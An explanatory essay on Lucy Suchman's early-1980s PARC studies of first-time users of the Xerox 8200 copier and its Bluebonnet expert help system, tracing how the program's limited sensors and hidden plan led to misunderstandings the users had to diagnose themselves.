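# What the Machine Could Not See: Suchman's Copier Help-System Studies and Today's Chat Assistants

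## What was the copier help system, and how did Suchman study it?

In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropology doctoral student working at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), filmed people using a large office photocopier for the first time. The copier came with a computer program, the expert help system, that chose which instructions appeared on a screen. An "expert system", in the language of the time, held a specialist's knowledge as facts and rules, in this case about running the copier. People still had trouble. Suchman attributed much of it to the program detecting only a few effects of what people did, and to people being unable to see the stored procedure the program used to interpret those effects.

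Her account went through several versions. A working paper from November 1982 covered an earlier round of observation, before the help system existed. Suchman submitted the main study as a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984, Xerox issued it as research report ISL-6 in February 1985, and a book followed in 1987. According to Duguid's *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action* (2012), the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), keeps the old text almost unchanged and adds a new introduction and opening chapter, about a hundred pages at the end, and footnotes that comment on the original.

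### From a complaint to a camera

The work began with unhappy customers. Xerox staff who supported the copier in the field passed on complaints that it was "too complicated", and the report puzzled the designers, as Suchman (1985) recounts in *Plans and Situated Actions*, because even the most elaborate photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Duguid gives the commercial background. Xerox competed by adding functions, which is no advantage if customers can only work three or four of them, and longer instructions threatened to swamp people. (Someone at the company is said to have proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first.)

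According to Henderson (2025), in *Xerox Operability Project*, a visitor from Xerox's service organisation asked PARC in December 1980 for help putting a display on a copier. Suchman and Austin Henderson, a computer scientist, made up the project's staff. They chose the Xerox 8200 and decided to watch people copying before anyone built a prototype.

Suchman started with about 20 hours of observation in working offices, where new users had the 8200 and its written instructions. According to Henderson's timeline, the two of them watched the machine in use at Stanford University and the nearby Stanford Research Institute in January and February 1981. People were visibly confused, which convinced her that the complaint had substance. But when she stood beside someone who could not work the copier, she could not tell what had gone wrong either, and the moment passed before she could work it out.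 She concluded that she needed a videotaped record.

PARC therefore became an 8200 customer and put the machine in an office with a camera. According to Henderson's chronology, people came by appointment from March to May 1981 and brought their own copying jobs. They thought aloud or worked with a partner while observers sat in the room. The copier did not yet have a help system.

### The program and its makers

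Richard Fikes, an artificial intelligence researcher at PARC, built the help system in 1981 and 1982 under the name Bluebonnet. In *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, his slides for a talk in Rochester, New York, Fikes (1983) credits the "analysis of naive users by Suchman and Henderson" as the basis for the system. So Suchman's first study informed the system's design, and her second study examined the assumptions behind that design.

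Suchman's methods chapter describes only a "large and relatively complex photocopier" and omits its model number, but the identification with Bluebonnet on the 8200 is secure. Fikes's slides list the program's stored procedure for a bound original, and its opening steps match the procedure that Suchman prints, including the conditions attached to them. Suchman (2000) also supports the identification in *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions*, an interview from August 1999, where she explains that colleagues built the expert system as a kind of coach and that her dissertation was about their project.

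Fikes objected that using the 8200's control panel required knowledge of the copier. The panel didn't help users decide where to put the original, and its questions became confusing when the original was a book. Bluebonnet asked only about the originals and the copies the user wanted: whether the document was bound, whether it was on standard paper, how many copies to make, whether to use one side of the sheet or both, and whether to staple them. The program used the answers to select a procedure, then displayed the instructions in order. If someone described a job the copier couldn't do, such as stapling a copy of more than 35 sheets, the program displayed an explanation of the problem and a suggested change.

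A plan in this system is a stored sequence of steps for a copying job, and the program treats the user as following it. As Suchman explains, the user's answers specify a job, the job determines the plan, and the program presents the plan as instructions. Since the user is carrying out the instructions, the designer can suppose that she is carrying out the plan. Copying looked like an unusually favourable case for predicting what users would do. People approach a copier to get something done, the machine limits what they can use it for and partly enforces the order of the steps, and a designer can specify what counts as doing each step correctly.

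### The bound-document job

Users in the transcripts repeatedly tried to make two-sided copies of a bound document, such as a journal. This took longer than a newcomer would expect, because the 8200 could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets. The user first had to copy the document page by page to get an unbound master copy, and then make two-sided copies from that.

Three parts of the machine matter. The recirculating document handler (RDH) is an automatic feeder that takes loose pages one at a time for copying and returns them to the stack. The Bound Document Aid (BDA), which sits under the RDH, holds an open book on a glass plate for copying. The document cover is a sliding shield inside the BDA that protects the user's eyes from the copier's light.

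To make the master, the user pulls a latch labelled "Bound Document Aid" and lifts the document handler up and to the left, which exposes the glass. She lays the book face down, centred on a mark called the registration guide, slides the document cover to the left until it latches, and presses Start. Then she slides the cover back, turns to the next page and repeats. When she runs out of pages, she lowers the document handler, loads the loose master copy into it with the first page on top, and presses Start again for the two-sided copies. The people on the tapes had trouble keeping their place in these steps, and they also had to find parts such as the latch. The user thinks of the job as one task, but the program handles it as two, and some of the worst trouble came in moving from the first to the second.

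### First-time users, left alone

To study the help system, Suchman gave participants tasks that she had already seen cause trouble for new users, then left them entirely on their own. She called this a sort of "uncontrolled experimentation", meaning that she arranged the situation but not what happened in it. The tapes can show what kinds of trouble arise and how they unfold. But because she chose the tasks for their difficulty, the tapes can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user with an ordinary job would run into these troubles.

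All the participants were new to the system. Its designers meant it to be self-explanatory, so newcomers were the fair test. Suchman also wanted beginners because they visibly puzzle out things that experienced users no longer have to, such as which part "the document cover" refers to. According to the 1999 interview, the participants ranged from her PARC colleagues to less technical people. Her methods chapter doesn't give the number of participants or sessions, and the tape numbers in the transcripts, such as 20 and 22, don't establish how many sessions there were. The chapter doesn't date the recordings either, but they must have been made between Fikes's building of the program and the 1984 dissertation.

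Some participants worked in pairs. This was optional, but Suchman encouraged it because two people who run a copier together have to explain themselves to each other. Each tells the other what she thinks the task is, what they have already done, and why they should try one thing before another. A psychologist could get something similar by asking a lone user to think aloud, but that talk would exist only because the psychologist asked for it, whereas partners explain things for each other's benefit. Suchman admits in a footnote that collaborating also shapes what partners do and say, and that she deliberately set this aside to concentrate on how the pair dealt with the machine.

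She also refused to decide beforehand what to look for. Observers in such research usually sort what they see into a fixed list of categories, called a coding scheme. Suchman explained her objection with a story from the philosopher John Searle, who credits it to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the end the two lists are identical, but neither describes how the man shopped, such as how he found the beans or chose between two brands of butter. If the detective had been sent to find out what grocery shopping involves, but given a form with blanks only for items bought, he would have learned only about the items. Copier instructions are like the shopping list, in that they state how things should turn out. Observers using a coding scheme built on them would find the steps of the procedure in people's behaviour because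 those steps were the categories they started with.

Interviews and written notes failed for a related reason. They preserve someone's account of what happened, which leaves out the passing circumstances Suchman wanted to study. Video still requires interpretation, but the analyst can replay the events and colleagues can check her reading against them. She transcribed each recording in four columns to compare what the user did and said with what the machine could register and display.

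### A famous film, probably from the earlier study

The film *When User Hits Machine*, from this period, has become better known than the transcripts. Duguid describes two men trying to photocopy some documents by following the machine's instructions, in what looks like deliberate comedy. One was Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, and the other was a senior computational linguist at PARC. Duguid tells the story as part of the study of the help system.

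Judging by the dates, the film most likely shows people struggling with a copier that had no expert help. MIT Technology Review reports that John Seely Brown, then a PARC lab manager, showed the film to Xerox management in 1982. Henderson dates the filmed sessions with the unaided copier to the spring of 1981, and Fikes was still working on Bluebonnet in 1982. Some doubt remains because the magazine mentions a second tape, of researchers trying to use the new 8200, which could mean the famous film shows a different machine. The transcripts that open Suchman's analysis evidently come from a different pair, one of whom calls the other Jean.

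A second legend credits Suchman with the large green copy button. In *Anthropology as Brand*, she calls this the opposite of her contribution, which was to question whether the green button worked.

### Recognising a plan, or reaching an understanding together

Suchman wanted to know what it would mean for a person and a machine to interact, not to criticise one copier. She thought the answer depended on how people manage to interact with each other. She set out to explain what she called mutual intelligibility, meaning that each party can make adequate sense of what the other is doing and saying. Two accounts of it were available.

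Cognitive science, which studies the mind largely through computer models, explained understanding as the recognition of plans. A person forms a plan to reach a goal and acts on it. An observer understands the action by working out the plan behind it, relying on shared conventions for expressing intentions and knowledge of what usually happens in familiar situations. If I see you put on a coat and pick up an umbrella, I infer that you plan to go out in the rain. The help system uses this account but skips the hard part, inferring the user's purpose, because she states it at the start.

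Suchman drew her alternative from ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies the everyday methods people use to keep their dealings orderly. She calls its subject situated action, which is action that people work out in response to the circumstances of the moment, with plans as one resource among others. A plan made in advance has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which it will apply, and an account given afterwards leaves out the improvising that made the action succeed. She opens by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The Trukese navigator of the Pacific sets off towards an objective and steers by wind, waves and stars. He can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that the European, despite his chart, also steers the Trukese way. On this view, people also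 produce mutual understanding as they go, using what both can see and hear and catching the points where their understandings diverge.

That last activity is repair, the ways people notice and fix trouble in hearing or understanding each other. When a child counts "four, five, six, eleven", a listener can say "Eleven?" to show both that there is a problem and where it is. Sometimes the speaker catches the trouble first. In one medical interview that Suchman cites, a doctor asks a patient whether she has ever had palpitations, and the patient says no, her feet don't hurt, though they swell sometimes. Her reply has the form of an answer, but the doctor can tell from it that she doesn't know the word, so he explains that he means the heart beating very fast, and she answers again. The patient had no idea that anything was wrong until he corrected it. If he had missed the clue or let it go, the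 interview would have seemed to go on normally.

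## What could the machine detect, and what could the user see?

The doctor in the medical interview could put his patient right because he heard her whole answer. The expert help system had far less to go on, and its users had only a partial view of how it chose the next instruction. Suchman describes each side by its "situation", meaning whatever it can draw on to interpret the other. The user arrives with ideas about copiers and adds what she learns from reading the display and trying things. The machine has the plan its designer wrote, plus sensors that register some changes in the copier. (Suchman adds that she isn't crediting the machine with intentions by talking this way.)

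### From the first display to the next instruction

A session starts with the user describing the job on a display that Suchman numbers 0. In a handout for a demonstration of the system, Fikes lists the rules that match the description to a plan. If the original is bound and the user wants two-sided copies, stapled copies, or several collated sets, the program chooses a plan that first makes an unbound master copy. A single plain copy from a book needs no master, so its plan is shorter. In the planning program from Xerox PARC (1983), the longer plan consists of two ordinary plans joined by an instruction to use the copy just made as the original from then on.

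The user then sees one display at a time. Some displays only describe what the copier is doing. The others give instructions, often several, and the last instruction on each calls for an action the machine can detect. When the machine detects that action, the program brings up another display.

For example, the display for putting a book on the glass ends with an instruction to slide the document cover shut. No sensor registers the book. When the program detects the cover closing, it treats that as evidence that the user has followed all the other instructions on the display. The code from Xerox PARC makes this inference explicit by pairing the check on the cover with the sentence "The first page to be copied is on the glass." If the user has misread an earlier instruction, the error goes unnoticed, and the appearance of the next display seems to confirm that every step was done correctly.

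Suchman distinguishes two ways a machine can give a relevant response. It can detect what the user has done and work out what the action means, or it can give responses that the designer prepared in advance by predicting what users would do. The help system used prediction to seem responsive. It also enforced part of the order in which users acted, which made the predictions more reliable. On the tapes, for instance, the on-screen Start button appears only when the program is ready for the user to press it.

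### What the sensors registered

The machine could detect more than button presses, although Suchman's own illustration of the design has a user pushing "button x". It registered selections on the display, such as answers about the job, Proceed, Start, Help and Change Task Description. It also registered changes in the copier's state, including ones the user made without pressing a button, such as raising the document handler, shutting the document cover, putting paper in the feeder or emptying the output tray.

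In his slides, Fikes counts 93 fields of machine state. Most of the fields named in the monitoring program from Xerox PARC (1983) concern the copier's insides and control panel, such as jam switches, service doors, and the temperature of the part that fuses the image to the paper. Only a few carry information about what the user has been doing.

Even those few hold very little information. One field records whether there is a document in the document handler, but not how many sheets there are, which pages they are or what order they are in. The order matters for two-sided copies, because the copier prints all the back sides in one pass and all the front sides in another, and the user has to load the pages with the last page on top for the first pass. The planning code marks the pages as reversed as soon as the program displays the loading instruction, before anyone has touched the paper.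 After that, the program treats any paper in the document handler as the right pile in the right order.

After displaying an instruction, the monitoring program repeatedly read the copier's state until it differed from the last saved reading. The program did not detect speech, pointing, glances at the diagram or puzzled pauses, so it could not have distinguished two people arguing about a latch from two people who had left the room.

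Suchman slightly overstates the case when she writes that the system had no record of the history behind a user's situation. The program kept a few yes-or-no marks, such as whether it had copied the first page and whether it had finished the back sides. By July 1983 it also had a mark for whether the master copy was complete. It kept no record of earlier attempts, their order, or what had gone wrong with them.

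The code is good evidence of how the design worked, but weaker evidence of what happened inside the program at a given moment on a tape. Suchman doesn't identify the version her participants used, and the July 1983 wording doesn't match what they read aloud. That code has users pull a latch labelled "LIFT", while the people on the tapes read out "Bound Document Aid". Another version of the planning program dates from January 1985 (Xerox PARC, 1985).

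### Working backwards from the last step

Instructions given in a fixed order annoy anyone who has already done some of the steps. In *Bluebonnet*, a one-page summary, Fikes advertises that users can do steps out of order or before the instruction appears. He also wanted to avoid working out in advance every situation that might follow each step, so he attached requirements to steps and had the system begin every check at the end of the procedure.

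Suchman prints the procedure for copying the first page of a bound document. In outline:

| Step | Action | Requirements, and where to go if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program sets the control panel | None |
| 2 | Display the instruction to raise the document handler | None |
| 3 | Display the instruction to place the original and close the document cover | None |
| 4 | Program makes the copier ready | None |
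| 5 | Display the instruction to press Start | Panel set (step 1); document handler raised (step 2); document cover closed (step 3); copier ready (step 4) |
| 6 | Complete the printing | Copier printing (step 5) |

The program runs through it like this:

1. Go to the last step and check its requirements in order.
2. If a requirement fails, go back to the step listed beside it and check that step's requirements in the same way.
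3. On reaching a step with no failed requirement, carry it out, which may mean displaying its instruction.
4. Wait for the copier's state to change, then start again from the last step.

Suchman's Sequence I shows this working. Jean and her partner want two-sided copies of a bound document, so they have to begin with the master copy. The program starts at step 6, finds that the copier isn't printing, and goes back to step 5. The first requirement there fails because the panel isn't set, so the program goes to step 1 and sets it. On the next run the panel requirement is met, but the document handler is still down, so the program goes to step 2 and shows the women the instruction to pull the latch and lift up to the left.

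Jean reads this out while her partner struggles with the latch, then reads it again. Her partner looks at the picture, sees that "the whole thing" has to come up, and raises the document handler. The sensor registers the change. The program starts from the end again, gets past the panel and the document handler, and stops at the document cover, so the display changes to the instructions for placing the original. Jean's partner works out which line is the registration guide. They look in the wrong place for the document cover before finding it. When they close it, the last requirement that depended on them is met, and the instruction to press Start appears.

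Shortly afterwards they discover that their original is larger than standard paper. In Sequence II they go back to the job description, select a reduction in size, and tell the program to proceed. The book is still on the glass with the document cover closed over it. Jean's partner predicts that the Start button will come up in a minute, because it did before. The program goes back from step 6 to step 5 and sets the panel for the new job. Every other requirement already holds, so it skips the instructions for the document handler, the glass and the cover and goes straight to the instruction to press Start.

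The partner's prediction came true, although the first time the program had displayed two sets of instructions before reaching Start. The users noticed nothing odd, and Suchman takes that as the mark of the program's success. You wouldn't expect a friend helping you redo a copy to tell you to put the book on the glass again, because she would remember that it was there. The program got the same result without remembering the book or having a sensor for it, because it only needed to check that the cover was closed. In the abstract of her report, Suchman calls this insensitivity to particular circumstances both a central resource of the design and a fundamental limitation.

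### Doing the job again, in two senses

By Sequence III on the same tape, Jean and her partner have finished the master copy and tried to make two-sided copies from it, but the pages have come out in the wrong order. The copier cannot detect the error because it has no access to what is printed on the page. The two decide to try again. They leave the job description as it was, because they still want two-sided copies of a bound document, and wait for the Start button.

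Instead, the machine displays the instruction to raise the document handler. The program goes back from step 6 to step 5, sets the panel, and checks whether the document handler is raised. It is down, so the program goes to step 2, which gives that instruction. To the two women, a lowered document handler fits with having finished the book and moved on to loose pages, but in the procedure for a bound original it means that the work has not begun. The master copy may have been in the feeder at that moment, but none of the six steps checks for it.

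Suchman traces the trouble to the phrase "doing the job again". The women mean making the two-sided copies again from the master they already have, but the program starts any two-sided job with a bound original by making a master. The right description would have been two-sided copies from an *unbound* document, but nothing prompted the display to suggest it. The July 1983 code suggests a further cause, if it resembles the version on the tape. Each time a plan starts, the monitoring program creates a new record of the job, with the marks for completed work blank. When the women told the program to proceed, it would have lost any mark it had for their master copy.

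Jean's partner expects the program to continue "after it realizes that we've done all that". Eight seconds pass in silence. In Sequence IV, Jean suggests that they may need to change the task description. They open it, decide not to change anything, and proceed. The instruction to raise the document handler appears again.

Then Jean suggests lifting the document handler and putting it down again. "Maybe it'll think we're done," she says, and her partner laughs. It was a shrewd guess, since the program responded to the positions of parts and could not check whether the work had been done. She raises the document handler, which meets the program's requirement, and the display moves on to the instructions for placing the original. But when she lowers it, the requirement is no longer met. The next check detects that the document handler is down, and the display returns to step 2, at which she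 says, "It did something."

According to Suchman, the trick failed only because Jean moved the wrong part. If she had also opened and closed the document cover, the program would have accepted it. That seems right for this step, since with the document handler up and the cover closed, the next instruction would have been to press Start. But in the procedure in Fikes's slides, the program registers the first page as copied only after the copier has printed something, so Jean would probably have had to copy the empty glass before the display moved on.

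Eventually Jean proposes a better way out, going back to the beginning to "erase that thing about the bound document" and answering no when the display asks whether the original is bound. "Not anymore," her partner says. They make the change, and the program selects a plan for unbound originals. Their first description was still true of the job as a whole but no longer true of the part they were doing. The program had no access to what they said about this, so they could tell it only by redescribing the job.

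### Four columns

In Suchman's four-column transcripts, the outer two columns hold what one side has and the other lacks. The middle two hold the traffic between them: the user's actions that the machine detects, and the machine's effects that the user can see. Here is part of Sequence I, with the transcript condensed:

| User's actions not available to the machine | User's actions available to the machine | Machine's effects available to the user | Design rationale |
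|---|---|---|---|
| Jean reads out the instruction about the latch, and both women turn to the copier. Jean points to the latch. | None | Instructions for pulling the latch and lifting to the left | The user needs to raise the document handler to copy a bound document |
| Her partner struggles. Jean reads the instruction again. Her partner looks at the picture and realises that the whole unit lifts. | None | The same display | The same |
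| None | The partner raises the document handler | Instructions for placing the original and closing the document cover | The document handler is up, so the user is ready to place the original |

Almost everything needed to understand the episode is in the left-hand column. Suchman could follow what the two women were trying to do, and the layout helped her see that she did so mostly by listening to their talk and, after that, by watching their hands and eyes. The program had only the second column, which she compares to looking through a keyhole. Someone reading only that column would learn that the document handler went up, but not that raising it had been difficult.

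Jean, who could see and hear everything in the left-hand column, gave the kind of help the designers wanted from the program. She broke the instructions into pieces and reread them when she saw her partner struggling. She asked "Got that?" and offered to read the next part again. Suchman notes in a footnote that Jean could do this because she was attending to her partner's actions and difficulties.

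The user couldn't see what is in the fourth column, so access was limited on both sides. The plan directly determined the program's behaviour, but the user had to reconstruct the plan from one display after another. She couldn't see the list of requirements or that the program began its check at the end. The displays also didn't show which of the instructed actions the copier would register. Jean's trick with the document handler was an experiment to find out.

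The user couldn't be sure whether a display was a response to her. In Sequence VII, two users read that they need the Bound Document Aid, and one of them begins to ask "Where is—". Before she finishes, the display changes to a picture of it. The display changes because the program has just finished setting the control panel, but the picture looks like a prompt answer to her question.

Users could see some of the system's reasoning. That pair were reading an overview of the job, from which they could learn that they had to make an unbound copy first. The July 1983 code adds a short purpose to many instructions, such as closing the document cover "to provide an eye shield from the copier lights", and a status window lists the program's assumptions. When instructed to press Start, a user of that version would have seen the assumption that her first page was on the glass. She could check it,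 but no button let her reply that it was wrong.

The same code contains a routine that would have shown the user more of the fourth column. Under the heading "We are now:", it would have listed the current step followed by the larger steps it served, so a user could read that she was opening the document handler in order to position the first page, and so on up the plan. The routine never runs because someone set its condition to a value that is always false. If it had run during Jean's second attempt, the list would probably have included "Completing the making of the unbound copy", a job she knew she had already done.

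## What went wrong when the two views came apart?

A user of the copier could not see the program's list of requirements, yet after every display she had to decide whether her last action had been right and what to do next. Because she didn't know the machine, according to Suchman, she fell back on what she knew about talking to people. These habits of conversation helped users through much of the procedure, but they also made some mistakes very hard to spot.

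### What users carried over from conversation

People hear each remark as a response to the one before it. If I ask whether you are coming and you say you have to work, I hear a no, even though you haven't mentioned coming, because I was waiting for an answer. Conversation analysts, who closely study recordings of ordinary talk, call this conditional relevance. Once someone has asked a question, listeners treat whatever follows as an answer or as a failure to give one.

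Silence gets its meaning in the same way. If I call your name and hear nothing, the silence is yours because it was your turn to speak. I may assume you didn't hear and call again. If I know you heard, I'll start to wonder how I offended you. Suchman quotes the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff on the telephone, which follows the same pattern when it rings, pauses for an answer, and rings again. Schegloff adds that some people politely let a ring finish before they pick up.

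Repetition is harder to interpret. People seldom repeat a request word for word unless they think the other person didn't hear it, and they rephrase if they suspect a misunderstanding. Either way, someone who gets the same request twice has reason to think her first response failed. But a repeated instruction may also mean "again", as when someone helping you unload a van says "next one" for every box.

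Applied to the copier, these habits gave users three expectations:

- A new instruction means that the last action was right.
- No response means that the last action is somehow incomplete.
- The same instruction again means either "do that again" or "you made a mistake".

Users often interpreted the machine's lack of response correctly. In Sequence XV, two users reach the instruction to remove their copies from the output tray, and one of them takes the originals out of the document handler instead. The display doesn't change. After 15 seconds they look at the instruction again, realise that the output tray is a different part, and find it in the picture. The program displayed no error message, but the users took the unchanged display as a sign that they had made a mistake.

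### Advice from a table of random numbers

Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, had already shown how readily people find a purpose behind the replies they get. Suchman uses one of his experiments to explain this. He evidently reported it in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), a paper he first circulated in 1959. He cut the report from the shortened 1961 version for lack of space.

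According to ReviseSociology's *Ethnomethodology* (2024), a page for sociology students, the experiment took place in a university's psychiatry department, and the students taking part believed they were trying a new form of psychotherapy. Each student summarised a personal problem and then used an intercom to question a counsellor in the next room, who could answer only yes or no. He was not a real counsellor, and a table of random numbers had fixed the order of his answers in advance, half of them yes and half no.

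The students took the answers as advice. One asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, and the answer was no. He reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study, though the counsellor had said only "no". When an answer contradicted an earlier one, some students decided that the counsellor had learned more in between and changed his mind, or that he had some deeper purpose. Others reinterpreted the earlier answers, or found a meaning in their own question that made the odd answer fit. Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation. People treat what they see and hear as evidence of an underlying pattern, then use the pattern to interpret the evidence.

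Suchman thinks the result also helps explain the success of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's typed remarks into questions. Weizenbaum held that the person typing supplied the apparent intelligence, and Garfinkel's students had made sense even of replies chosen at random.

The sham counsellor's answers were random, but a designer had written each of the copier's displays for a user at a particular point in the job. Users who looked for a purpose behind a display were therefore right that it had one, but wrong about what had triggered it. Copier users could also look at the pages in the tray, whereas the students had nothing outside the conversation to test their advice against. The experiment is good evidence of how freely people attribute intentions, but it can't show how long they will hold on to a theory of the machine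 once the pages start coming out wrong.

### Closing the wrong cover

After raising the document handler and putting her book on the glass, the user reads an instruction to slide the document cover to the left, over the original, until it latches. A newcomer has no particular reason to know that "document cover" means the small shield inside the Bound Document Aid (BDA). Suchman prints sequences from three pairs who took the whole BDA for the cover and lowered it over the book, as you would close the lid on an ordinary copier.

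Closing the BDA also lowered the document handler, so at its next check the program went back to the instruction to pull the latch and raise it. If the users did this and then closed the BDA again, the program would return to the same instruction. Suchman points out in a footnote that they were unlucky, because closing the BDA was the only wrong action the machine would have responded to at that point. After any other mistake the display would have stayed the same, and they would have realized that something was wrong.

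In Sequence XIV, Jean and her partner enter the loop. The partner asks whether the document cover is "this", meaning the BDA. Jean starts to close it and hesitates, because the instruction said left. They check the panel on closing the cover, which describes sliding it firmly to the left. The BDA comes down, the display changes, and one of them concludes they must have done it. The other says she didn't slide anything, she "just banged it down", and laughs. The direction and the word "slide" were both good reasons to think they had the wrong part. The change of display outweighed them, because the two women assumed the next thing to appear must be the next instruction.

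In Sequence XXII they solve the problem by repeating the steps. They read the instruction to raise the document handler, agree that they have already done it, and decide to do it again anyway. When they go through the instructions for placing the book, they stop this time at the words "document cover" and look inside the BDA instead of at it. They read the explanatory panel aloud again, and Jean finds the sliding shield. They close it, the Start button appears, and they work out that they had been closing the big thing when they should have been closing the little one. Suchman evidently left this stretch out of the middle of Sequence I, since both sequences end with nearly the same words.

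In Suchman's view, redoing an action often exposes a misunderstanding because people see the action differently the second time. The pair repaired the trouble this way, and the reappearing instruction helped by sending them back to the BDA. But the machine would have shown anyone the same instruction when the document handler was down. The instruction didn't mention the cover or indicate that they had made a mistake, so they diagnosed the problem entirely on their own.

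A loop like this rarely happens between people. If I ask you to open the window and you do, I don't ask you again in the same words. The closest parallel Suchman can find is a bad telephone line. One caller says "hello?" to check that the other is there, and the other says "hello", but neither can tell whether the word is an answer or another attempt to get one, and they may go on like that for some time. Usually one of them breaks the loop by asking "Can you hear me?", which can only be a question. The copier's users had no similar way to break theirs. In person, we normally tell someone that we've already done what they ask, and show them only if telling isn't enough. According to Suchman, part of learning to use the copier was discovering that telling it never worked.

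In Sequence VIII, a second pair makes several guesses about which part is the document cover before they get past the problem. One of them grasps the document handler, then pulls at a belt in the feeder, and finally decides that the whole BDA must be the cover. The display says that the cover shields the user's eyes from the copier's lights. This explains why she should close the cover, but she wanted to know which part it was.

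Once in the loop, they reread the instruction, check that they have done everything in it, and in Sequence XXIII conclude that the machine is "supposed to do it by itself". They wait, and nothing happens. Later, in Sequence XXIV, one of them asks why it wants them to release the document handler. The displayed reason is that raising the handler allows the user to place the book on the glass. The designer wrote that line for every user on every occasion, but the woman who asked takes it as an answer about this occasion and infers that their book isn't lying on the glass properly.

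The users' explanation was rather good because it accounted for the repeated instruction, which would keep appearing until they placed the book correctly, and suggested what to do. But it assumed that the copier could detect how the book was lying, when no sensor registered that there was a book. The student who decided that his counsellor must have had a deeper purpose had reasoned in much the same way.

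This pair escaped the loop much later in the transcript, in Sequence XI, when one of them read the instruction again, noticed the word "slide", and found the part that slides. Suchman writes in her summary that misunderstandings people would easily clear up face to face become "fatal" between a person and a machine. That is too strong for the loop, because two of the three pairs escaped, though slowly, by rereading the instructions and handling the parts.

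### A request for help

The third pair, who asked the machine for help, had already guessed successfully once. In Sequence XII, unsure how to work the latch, they decide to just push it down, and to their alarm the BDA starts to open. The display moves on, so they learn after the fact what the instruction meant. When they reach the document cover in Sequence XX, one of them again suggests just pushing it down. The BDA closes and the display changes again.

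This pair recognise the instruction when it comes back. "Oh, we already did that," one of them says. They study the display for seven seconds and ask each other what to do now. They needed to know that their own action had sent the copier back to an earlier state, but recognising the instruction didn't tell them that.

Sequence VI is Suchman's fullest account of what happens next. The two users go through the instruction line by line, saying "We did that" after each one. With nothing left to do on this display, they look for another way forward and choose the button for changing the task description. The questionnaire from the start of the session appears. Their surprise suggests that they wanted the next instruction and did not mean to redescribe the job. One says they have already filled this in, and the other wonders whether they have to do it again for the next page. They laugh, look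 around the machine, and select Help.

The program responded by asking the users to choose the question they wanted help with. It tied each request for help to the display on screen at the time, so it offered to clarify the questionnaire. The users wanted to know why the questionnaire had come back and, more fundamentally, why the copier kept telling them to open something they had already opened. No choice on the screen matched either question. If they had pressed Help one display earlier, they would presumably have got an explanation of how to raise the document handler, which they already knew how to do.

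The designer assumed that a user asking "what next?" wants the next step of the current procedure. She usually does, but she may use the same words to ask how to get out of the procedure, or what to do because it seems to have gone wrong. A person can tell from the situation which question she is asking. The program could use only the current display, so it treated every request as a question about that display.

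The help also did some harm. The two women thought they still had to answer the questionnaire. One objected that they had already done all that, and the other replied, "Well, maybe not for this page." They had taken the repetition to mean "do it again" and now had a new false belief, that users have to describe the job again for every page. The printed sequences don't show how this pair resolved the confusion.

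### One copy instead of five

The users in Sequence XXV had made no mistake. They wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They had put the first page on the glass, closed the right cover and pressed Start, and a single copy had come out. This was correct, because this copy was part of the loose master. The display then showed the instruction to slide the document cover back and remove the original.

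One of them looks at the output tray and says they were supposed to get five copies but have only one. Her partner looks at the tray, then at the display, and asks whether they really got only one. After a long pause, she asks, "What do we do then?" Another long pause follows while they both study the display.

Suchman calls this a false alarm. The new instruction implied that everything was fine, but the single copy in the tray implied that something had failed. If something had failed, the new instruction was irrelevant, and the display offered nothing else. The program detected no trouble to respond to, because one copy of one page matched the expected result. Both sides had misunderstood in a sense, but the users thought the machine had misunderstood how many copies they wanted, when in fact they had misunderstood the order in which the job would be done.

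The overview near the start had explained that order, but it was no longer on the screen when the single copy came out. The new display correctly stated that the copier had copied the original on the glass, but this didn't help.

By Sequence XVII on the same tape, the pair assume that the other four copies will come out automatically, and they are waiting for them. They read an instruction through to its last step, which tells them to lower the document handler if there are no more pages, then wait 11 seconds. Nothing comes out. One asks whether they have to start over for five, and the other guesses that they "just have to do it five times". They sensibly take the lack of response to mean that they still have something to do, but they choose the wrong thing.

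They had not lowered the document handler. The designer saw this as the step that led into the second half of the job. Suchman suggests that users who thought the job was finished would have seen it as tidying up, like putting away the bowls after baking a cake, and would not have expected it to produce anything more. They must have lowered it eventually, because later on the same tape the pair who waited 15 seconds at the output tray in Sequence XV are copying from the document handler.

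Jean's partner briefly had a similar doubt in Sequence XVI. As they copied the first pages of their book, she began to ask about the two-sided copies. Jean told her that came afterwards, and that for now they were only getting the originals to put in the document handler. "Oh, you're right," her partner said. Jean didn't know the copier any better than the women with the single copy did, but she heard the question and understood the overall order of the job.

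### The first page of three

A user who sees trouble where there is none will at least stop and check what is happening. Suchman thinks the deeper problems come when the machine accepts a user's mistake, so nothing causes either of them to stop. She calls this a garden path and gives an example in Sequences XXVI to XXVIII.

Two users want four one-sided copies of a loose document that has three pages. The instruction is to place all of the originals in the document handler. One of them puts in the first page. There is no sign that they read the instruction, and Suchman suspects that they thought they already knew what to do, because earlier copiers took one page at a time. The session then goes like this:

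| What the user does | What she takes it to be | What the program registers | The next display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts page 1 in the document handler | Loading the first page to copy | There is a document in the handler | Press Start to produce four copies |
| Selects Start, and four copies come out | Finishing page 1 | The copies are complete | Remove the originals from the document handler |
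| Takes page 1 out | Making room for page 2 | The handler is empty | Remove the copies from the output tray |
| Puts page 2 in | Starting on page 2 | There is a document in the handler | Remove the originals from the document handler |

The third column would have been the same if her document had been one page long and she had then put a sheet back. Nearly everything on the displays fitted both accounts of what was happening. "All of your originals" can mean one sheet, and four copies of the document in the handler were also four copies of page 1.

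Someone could have caught the mistake as the copies came out. She said, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the display. Suchman notes that the remark was really a request for confirmation. Anyone who knew this copier would have gathered from "the first" that there were more pages, and would have told her to put them all in together. The display showed a message that the copies had been made, which was true and brief enough to fit what she already thought, and she said, "Okay."

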